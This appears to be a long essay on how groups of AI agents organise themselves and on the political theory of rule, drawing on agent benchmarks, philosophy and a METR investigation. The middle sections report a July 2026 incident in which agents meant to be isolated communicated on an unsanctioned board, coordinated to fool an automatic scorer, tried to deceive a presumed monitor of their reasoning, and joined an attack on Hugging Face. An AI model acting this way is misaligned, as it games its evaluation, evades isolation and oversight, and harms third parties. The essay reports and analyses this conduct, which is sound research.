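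On PinchBench, each model did best under a different institution. The Tang China institution was the best of the seven for MiniMax and the worst for Gemini. Its reviewer caught errors for one model, but with Kimi it rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and Kimi ran out of steps on 18 of the 23 tasks before the reviewer approved anything.

Fei and colleagues emphasise that the best and worst arrangements differ by more than 57 percentage points within a single model. For MiniMax, those arrangements are Tang China and the single agent. When only the seven institutions are compared, MiniMax's gap is 45 points, but the gaps for the other two models are close to 60. On ClaweBench the gaps shrink to between 8 and 12 points. The three simple chains of command have the highest averages on that benchmark, and Edo Japan drops from first place to second from last. Each score comes from one run, so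 some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

The experiment also varied more than the flow of messages. The agents' prompts described the character of their institution, and the designs ranged from one to ten agents and used very different amounts of computation. With MiniMax, the American design used about 123,000 tokens per task and the single agent about 9,000. Kim and colleagues, who gave every arrangement an equal budget, found no average advantage for teams. The results are good evidence that no single form of organisation suits every model and task, but poor evidence about the merits of federalism or Athenian voting.

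A design can also rely on separate roles more than on rank. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system in which one agent drafts a text, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The software blocks the third agent's access to the sources, so it cannot break this rule. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classed 52 per cent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed 69 per cent of its projects, and the successful ones took an average of 4.3 rounds of revision.

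In one case, Waites gave the system a task that it could complete only by inventing material. Over five rounds it went from attempting the task to refusing it and proposing alternatives, although nobody had told it to. The result is encouraging, but Waites did not compare the system with one whose agents could all see everything, and all the agents used one family of models. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. Even if separate roles do explain the result, someone outside the group still has to set the access rights.

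### Conventions, sovereigns and a social network

AI agents can form simple conventions without a designer. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents and rewarded both if they chose the same name from a list. The agents remembered only their own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on a single name. This is a problem of pure coordination, like the two copies' choice of a file format. Agents that share a limited resource face a harder problem. Fei and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 simulation, as evidence that such agents need explicit institutions to cooperate.

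*Artificial Leviathan* (2024) tested whether agents would create a ruler by putting them in a simulated world where they had to struggle for food and land. The agents began in unrestrained conflict, later authorised a single sovereign, and then lived in peace, much as Thomas Hobbes said people would. But the designers had given the agents psychological drives and built the world with Hobbes's theory in mind. The training data of any large language model also contains many summaries of that theory, so the agents may have been repeating a familiar story.

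Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, offers evidence on a much larger scale, but nobody can reliably separate what the agents contributed from what people did. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, intended it for AI agents, with people only watching, and agents were soon posting manifestos and the doctrines of a new religion. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned the roughly 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as one. Owners also chose the instructions for the genuine agents.

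### The message board of July 2026

The best-documented case of agents organising themselves is one that nobody planned. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them began communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and it made the study with a researcher from Redwood Research.)

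The agents had different tasks but a strong common interest in finding a general way to fool the automatic scorer, because many of the tasks could not be solved by the permitted method. The first message on the board asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board and had sent over a thousand messages.

They soon developed rules for using it. Agents gave themselves names and used words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner" to avoid interfering with each other's work. When the main list of messages became too long to read comfortably, one agent created a personal mailbox and told others to use it. Another agent had done the same a few hours earlier and received no messages, but this time the idea spread. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys for checking their signatures, though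 one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The mailboxes fit the finding of Mengistu and colleagues that networks form nested modules when connections take resources to maintain. Agents divided the board's traffic because finding the relevant messages among thousands took much more effort than sending one. This division also let the group grow far beyond the three or four members that Kim and colleagues consider practical when every agent debates with every other.

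Leaving out files and unclassified entries, about 53 per cent of messages shared information or ideas, 27 per cent were questions or requests, and only about 5 per cent were classified as coordination. Most messages therefore did not involve giving or taking orders, although some of the requests may have assigned work.

Some agents nevertheless acted as leaders. About ten hours after the board began, its founder passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more budget left. The newcomer became the main coordinator of the attempts to fool the scorer. It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received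 work that originated with this coordinator.

Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and divided participants among different lines of work. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined, though few seem to have been ordered to. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time. The classifiers found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and a direct assignment or division of labour in only 25.

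*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) describes leadership on the board as a function that the network produced, with several agents leading at different times. This fits the evidence better than press descriptions of the group as a "hive mind" or a "hierarchical quasi-government", because coordinators came and went while their projects continued. The board's founder chose to hand over its work, whereas a Claude Code team has a fixed lead.

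Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an external process ended them. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by then. Activity fell sharply, but by the next day another agent was coordinating some of the remaining agents. The episode cannot show how well the group would have coped with losing only its leaders, because it lost many ordinary members too.

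### Obedience without much force

Some agents took serious risks for the sake of the group. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that might end their own work. One such agent wrote "We should obey collective", then tried to postpone the experiment, and seems to have given in after another agent reminded it of its promise. But another, which had proposed one of these experiments, cancelled its attempt because the risk to its task was greater than the likely benefit to others.

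Agents also followed the rules unevenly. One agent obeyed a HOLD and noted that many others were violating it. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. In a more successful case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate hesitated to replace it, looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and took over again.

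The coordinators therefore had weak authority, because other agents treated their assignments as reasons to act. They seem to have had very little dominance. The pressure METR describes consisted mainly of arguments and reminders of promises, not threats. Relations among the agents were close to anarchy in the technical sense, though all the agents ran on systems that a company could shut down.

It is less clear that they formed a society in Lee and colleagues' sense, whose members can pursue their own objectives even when these conflict with the group's. Each agent had its own task, and some hesitated to give it up. But about 95 per cent of those in the attack were instances of a single internal OpenAI model, and the agents behaved more like a team of copies in that METR noticed none that simply let others do the work.

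The agents also shared a mistake, as copies tend to. They had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would read the records of their work to see how they had reached their answers. They spent much of their effort over several days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI was not using. The agents were better at correcting errors when new evidence kept arriving. When one of them predicted an imminent wave of computer restarts, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong.

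### Imitation, training and temporary limits

Grinbaum points out that the agents got words such as "veto", "owner" and "sacrifice" from human writing. A model that has learned how programmers talk on a shared project can reproduce their roles without any deeper pressure to have roles. Imitation probably explains much of the vocabulary, but it seems less able to explain the timing, since mailboxes appeared when the list had become unwieldy and signatures after a case of mistaken identity. Even if the agents borrowed these solutions from people, they seem to have used them to solve problems they had.

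Training may explain more, since a researcher told METR that the agents had learned from it to collaborate with others in certain cases. The agents may have organised themselves only in the sense that nobody intended them to on this occasion. Someone could test this by giving the same tasks and board to models without such training, and to agents whose gains came at each other's expense.

The records were so long that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR warns that the resulting anecdotes may make the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. Grinbaum adds that the reasons an agent writes down may not be the real causes of its behaviour. The number of messages and the spread of conventions are therefore firmer evidence than any account of the agents' loyalty.

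Present limits on the models may also be temporary. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so members of a team have to work from summaries of what the others know. A longer context would let one agent do more alone, which, given the 45 per cent threshold, could make many of today's teams unnecessary. But agents might also learn to share their internal states directly instead of writing messages, as Kim and colleagues mention, and that would make teams more efficient. It is hard to say which change would matter more.

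The incident shows that current agents can produce rules, a division of work and replaceable coordinators without a plan from above. This counts against the idea that large groups need one fixed ruler to act together. It is much weaker evidence for Wentworth's forecast about capable agents in general, because these agents had similar goals and little to gain from dominating each other. Rival agents competing for scarce computing power might have behaved very differently.

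### Large data centres and central decisions

Computing power for AI is becoming concentrated in ever larger data centres, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak observed in July 2026. The location of computers does not determine who makes the decisions, so this trend is not necessarily a step towards a single directing mind. In the Hugging Face incident, one company ran all the agents, but no agent directed the whole group and the company had not intended them to communicate. One AI could also govern machines scattered around the world.

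Putting agents close together shortens the delay both when they report to a centre and when they deal directly with each other as equals, so it does not favour either form of organisation.

Concentrated hardware affects who can control AI agents more than how the agents organise themselves. The owner of a large data centre can stop every agent in it at once, however freely those agents organise. People would lose this means of control if the agents were spread over millions of privately owned machines. However, an AI system that gained control of a few large sites could stop its rivals there in the same way.

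## What follows for political theory, and what does not

The agents on OpenAI's message board coordinated without a fixed ruler, and an anarchist might take this as a hint that people could too. Writers on AI and politics easily confuse four separate claims: that AI systems would organise themselves without rulers, that they would value freedom from rule, that rule is unjustified, and that current models express opinions hostile to authority.

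Any one of these four claims can be true while the other three are false, and the table gives a case for each. In every case except the one in which rule is unjustified, some government has a right to rule, perhaps because everyone under it agreed to it.

| Claim | A case in which it alone is true |
|---|---|
| AI systems would organise themselves without rulers | Each system would gladly rule the others, but none is strong enough. Today's chatbots favour strict government. |
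| They would value freedom from rule | Nearly all systems hate taking orders, but one controls the computers and the rest obey it. Today's chatbots praise obedience. |
| Rule is unjustified | AI systems form a strict hierarchy and are content with it. Today's chatbots approve. Nobody at the top has any right to command. |
| Present models voice opinions hostile to authority | A chatbot rejects authority on questionnaires because its training rewarded such answers. Its successors work in a fixed hierarchy and don't mind. |

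Only the claim that rule is unjustified is a moral claim, so observations of AI systems alone could not establish it. Such observations could still weaken an argument for rule. If AI systems kept the peace without a ruler, it would be false that large groups of capable agents always need one. But people might still need one, because they lack abilities that AI systems might have, such as inspecting each other's programs and keeping perfect records of who cheated.

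### Opinions that models voice

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The test has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian, which the study glosses as "anarchist" and "statist". Most of the models had average scores on the libertarian left.

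The models' libertarian scores are weak evidence that they reject the state. Many of the test's social propositions concern topics such as drugs, sex and raising children, so a supporter of strong but tolerant government could also score as libertarian.

The scores were also unstable. Debevc and colleagues tried 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other features across 14 languages, and found that the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores. Letting a model reason in its own words before choosing an answer also shifted its position. The smallest models scored near the centre, but random answers also average out there, so these models may have had no political leaning to measure.

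Models hold some opinions more firmly than others. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that in disputes between countries, models tended to side with the country whose language the prompt used. But none of the prompting methods tested changed their stance on the blockade of Qatar. Developers could presumably train a model to hold other opinions just as firmly.

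Even when a model answers consistently, its answers may not predict its behaviour. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models matching items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The same model showed very different values in the two settings. Questionnaire answers are therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave as an agent, and even weaker evidence of how a group of its successors would organise itself.

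### Whether intelligence favours anarchist values

The anarchist William Gillis makes the most ambitious argument for a link between intelligence and anarchist values. He argues against the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal (one an agent pursues for its own sake), so a superintelligence might want only to calculate the digits of pi.

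Bostrom uses "intelligence" roughly for skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could plan brilliantly around this preference. The thesis is also compatible with moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because an agent might plan superbly and still be unable to understand them.

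In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) and later writing, Gillis argues roughly as follows:

1. An AI could become dangerously powerful only by doing original science and modelling human minds.
2. Such work would repeatedly overturn its picture of the world, including the concepts in which its goals were defined.
3. A mind with rigid goals could not cope with this. People cope because their values are fuzzy and they hold many perspectives at once, some of them taken from other people.
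4. A mind that works this way has a blurred sense of self, and its values drift.
5. Drifting values tend towards certain attractors. One candidate is keeping as many options open as possible, in as much of the world as possible.
6. Very capable minds would therefore tend to value the agency of others.

Gillis is much more confident that an AI's values would drift than he is about where they would end up. In the 2016 essay he accepts that a dangerous AI might drift towards weird and alien values, and he expresses only a "small small small hope" that it would see value in human minds. He later added that a superintelligence would have to change itself to understand people, and that empathy could subtly alter its values.

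The orthogonality thesis does not refute this argument. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wanted to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal, and makes no claim about how goals change as agents become more intelligent. Gillis can therefore grant that such agents are possible but deny that they are stable.

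#### Can a goal survive a new picture of the world?

The weakest early step is the claim that rigid goals cannot survive new science. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described the problem that Gillis takes up. In one example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its goal refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so it needs a new way to tell whether it has succeeded.

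de Blanc also worked out a case that a machine can solve. An agent believes that a corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. His program looks for the translation between the two pictures that best lets each predict what the other predicts. In the best result of ten runs, the new right-hand end matched the old one, so the agent's goal survived intact. Its sense of self played no part.

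A different goal would have fared less well. Suppose the agent wanted to stand in the third of the four places. The program matches the fourth of the five new places to the old third place, and matches the new middle place to it with a probability of about a half. The agent would now prefer the fourth place and value the middle one about half as much, although a person might have kept the third place as the goal. Small ambiguities like this could add up over thousands of revisions, which supports Gillis's argument. De Blanc also calls his method ad hoc and says that it is too slow for large models of the world. So a fixed goal can survive a change in the agent's model of the world, but nobody has shown that it could survive all the discoveries a superintelligence might make.

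Bostrom argues that an agent will usually try to resist drift in its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Gillis could answer that an agent cannot guard a goal once it no longer knows what the goal means. But the agent could prepare for this while the meaning was still clear, for instance by keeping a simpler model of the world in which to check its plans.

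Armstrong suggests a design that separates knowledge from goals. A superintelligent system answers questions about what various actions would lead to, and a separate AI of human ability picks the action that best serves its own goal. Together they would be superintelligent and could have nearly any goal. Gillis denies that minds able to survive such upheavals could keep their values separate from their knowledge in this way. His best argument is probably that the weaker AI would have to understand the answers, so the problem of translation would return. How serious that would be depends on the goal. For example, an AI that wanted to fill a warehouse with paperclips could still count them whatever physicists discovered about steel.

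#### From a blurred self to respect for others

Armstrong asks why anyone should expect capable minds to converge, even if they do drift. If nobody can give an AI the goal they intended, the errors might leave AIs with a wider range of goals rather than the same few.

Gillis's proposed attractor has a further difficulty. An agent that keeps its own options open has a reason to collect energy, computers and weapons, often at the expense of other agents' options. Gillis means options throughout a system, not just one agent's, but that broader aim already includes much of the regard for others that he wants to explain. He also believes that means tend to become ends, and warns that this happens when people pursue control. Bostrom expects agents with very different goals to seek resources as a means, so by Gillis's reasoning they could come to want power for its own sake.

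Understanding another mind does not necessarily lead to respect for it. Con artists are good at imagining what their victims think. A mind with a blurred boundary between itself and others might care about other minds, or it might absorb them, and Gillis allows for absorption. If AI systems came to regard one another as parts of themselves, they might well merge, and the result would be closer to a singleton than to anarchy.

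The human evidence is mixed. Armstrong lists scientists whose morals ranged from humanitarian to monstrous. The physicist Pascual Jordan is a clearer case against Gillis. In 1925 he helped found quantum mechanics, one of the deepest revisions of the scientific world picture, and in 1933 he joined the Nazi party. One man cannot disprove a tendency, but Jordan's career shows that a person can be open to new physics and still have contempt for freedom.

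Even if Gillis were right about every step, he would have shown only what capable minds value, which does not settle how they would live. Systems that valued freedom might still need an enforcer against one that did not. Gillis treats ethics as the study of what any mind would value if it thought hard enough. On that view, agreement among superintelligences would count as moral evidence about whether rule is unjustified, but he would also have to accept their verdict if they all came to admire hierarchy.

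### Efficiency and the right to rule

Much of the case for hierarchy among AI systems concerns speed or cost. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970) explains why such a case cannot settle who has a right to rule. He separates authority from the power to compel and distinguishes two senses of authority. A government has authority in the descriptive sense if its subjects believe they ought to obey it, and in the normative sense only if they really ought to.

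For Wolff, obedience means doing what someone commands because that person commands it, so giving good commands is not enough for authority in the normative sense. He imagines a passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders about the lifeboats because confusion would lead to deaths. The passenger would do the same if another passenger had started giving orders and everyone else was following them, so he is acting on his own judgement of the situation rather than obeying the captain.

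An efficient hierarchy may therefore lack authority. Suppose an AI seized control of a country's hospitals and ran them better than anyone had before. The good results would give patients and nurses a strong reason to follow its instructions, but they would have the same reason to follow any other system that did as well. Whether the AI took control legitimately would be a separate question.

An inefficient arrangement may have authority. Wolff holds that people with free will and reason have a duty to judge for themselves what they should do, and that this conflicts with a duty to obey a state. He allows one exception in theory, a direct democracy in which every law needs everyone's agreement. Each citizen then obeys only laws he has made himself. Lawmaking would be impractically slow, however. If 100 citizens each had a 99 per cent chance of approving a typical proposal, independently of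 the others, all of them would agree only about 37 per cent of the time.

*A Critique of Pure Anarchism* (2020) disputes Wolff's arguments about legitimacy and points out how much they rest on a duty to remain autonomous. His own examples suggest that this duty is not absolute. He accepts that it can be reasonable to let a doctor decide one's treatment, and wonders whether refusing to rely on experts is ever reasonable in a complex world. If deferring to experts can be reasonable, an AI's superior knowledge might justify some kinds of obedience.

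Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how competence could confer authority. Roughly, he held that a person has authority over others who would do better, by their own reasons, to follow that person's directives than to decide alone. The only competence that matters on this view is competence at serving the reasons that apply to the subjects, so an AI that ran an economy perfectly for its own purposes would gain no authority over anyone. Raz also excluded matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and many people would put the choice of a government among them.

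If a hierarchy failed, that would not show that it is wrong to rule others. Gillis thinks a central planner would plan badly, but as an anarchist he would presumably also object to one that planned well. If he objected to rule only because it is inefficient, a sufficiently clever machine could remove his objection.

### Consent and coercion among copies

Consent plays a large part in theories of legitimate rule, and copies or sub-agents may not be able to give it. In the simplest case, a sub-agent has no goals apart from its instructions, so it cannot want to refuse, and its agreement adds nothing to the order it received.

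Copies that share a goal have a reason to follow their coordinator, but it is much the same as the passenger's reason to follow the captain's orders on the sinking ship. They would follow any other copy that did the job equally well. In Wolff's strict sense, they are not obeying the coordinator and it has no authority over them, even if they carry out its assignments smoothly.

Developers could also train an AI to consent. If a company trained a model to accept shutdown and ran a thousand copies, every copy would agree because the company had decided that it should. Consent supports a right to command only if the party could have refused. An AI that freely accepted terms before someone copied it is a harder case. Each copy would remember accepting them, but it would also have to bear the consequences, perhaps with interests that the original never had.

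Coercion can arise even inside a single AI. To show that an AI could have almost any goal, Armstrong imagines combining a threatened agent and whoever threatens it in one program. One simple part measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the rest if progress is too slow. The rest is as capable as a person and wants above all to survive. The program looks from outside like one agent pursuing one goal, but its internal arrangement resembles forced labour. Armstrong adds that if the threatened part resembled a human, it might soon adopt the goal as its own, making the threat unnecessary.

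Coercion therefore seems to require only something that wants an outcome and something else that can threaten that outcome. Consent also requires a party that can refuse and that lasts long enough to be bound by what it agrees to. Bostrom suggests that AI agents able to exchange memories and skills might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of distinct persons, and that their goals might be what lasts longest. Such a population could have a lot of coercion but few members able to consent.

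### Politics hidden in the predictions

Political ideas can also shape predictions about AI before anyone draws a political conclusion from those predictions, for example through assumptions about motives. Bostrom repeats Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the woman attractive and never asked why the monster would. People who expect AI systems to lust after power or resent being ruled may be making the same mistake. An AI might pursue power or resist control as a means to some other goal, but that is a different prediction, and it depends on what the AI wants and what it can get.

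The arguments about AI organisation differ in how far they depend on such assumptions.

| Argument | What it assumes | Political premise |
|---|---|---|
| Computers cannot always agree if some fail or lose contact | How machines fail and how messages travel | None |
| Radner's trees of processors; Shalizi's estimate of the work of planning | A fixed goal and limited computing power | None |
| Cooperation in repeated games; Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's condition for a successful attack | Parties with conflicting goals | None, but somebody has to say what the parties want |
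| Carson on why hierarchies suppress information | Superiors gain at their subordinates' expense | A view of motives taken from human workplaces |
| Ajesiroo's rejection of hierarchy as domination | Which kinds of dependence are wrong | A moral judgement |
| The last two steps of Nozick's route to a state | People have rights, and those who restrict them owe compensation | A moral judgement |

Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge could go in either group. Its premise, that a planner would lack facts which only local people have, is a claim about information. To conclude that the planner would therefore be a bad ruler, we must also assume that a ruler ought to give people what they want.

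In *The Hermon Moment*, published in August 2026, Grinbaum interprets the Hugging Face agents through Rousseau's social contract, which makes the paper a good test of how political language affects the reading of evidence. Rousseau imagined people joining together in an act that immediately created a collective body with a will of its own, but his argument did not require the act to have taken place. Grinbaum finds no founding agreement in the records, but thinks the agents came to act as if they had made one.

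Grinbaum's main evidence is a loop he calls self-transcendence. An agent that copied a convention such as HOLD helped establish it. Agents that arrived later found the convention in place and treated it as a reason to pause. Grinbaum says the collective, which he calls the Board, had authority in this empirical sense, but he denies that it was legitimate.

The loop can be described plainly, without a political premise. Agents made rules together, and some later agents followed them. The idea of a social contract adds less than it seems to. Rousseau used it to explain how citizens could be bound by laws and remain free, since they had a share in making them. But most agents on the board encountered rules that others had already made, and nobody asked for their agreement. Grinbaum also writes of the agents recognising "offices", a word that suggests settled rules for appointing and removing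 people. The coordinators had no such rules, and the board's founder chose its own successor.

David Hume's account of convention fits the evidence better. Two men in a boat can row together without promising each other anything, because each pulls his oar as long as the other does. An agent could likewise respect HOLD because the others mostly did. But someone could also describe the same messages in Rousseau's terms, so they are poor evidence for either philosopher's politics.

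Grinbaum is most useful on how people retold the story. They turned temporary coordinators into "leaders", experiments that involved losses into "sacrifice" and conventions into "government". He compares this with an ancient Jewish legend in which two hundred angels plan a forbidden descent to Earth. Their leader fears that he alone will be punished, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum uses "Hermon moment" for a retelling that turns a gradual process into a founding scene of this kind. For instance, a later writer could easily present the board's first message as the birth of a nation, although it was only a request for help and agents had already set up another, less popular board.

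The choice of words affects who gets the blame. Grinbaum warns that readers who think of a "rogue AI collective" with a will of its own may pay less attention to the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. The collective had no stable membership and no procedure for holding it responsible, whereas OpenAI has managers, a legal address and a bank account.
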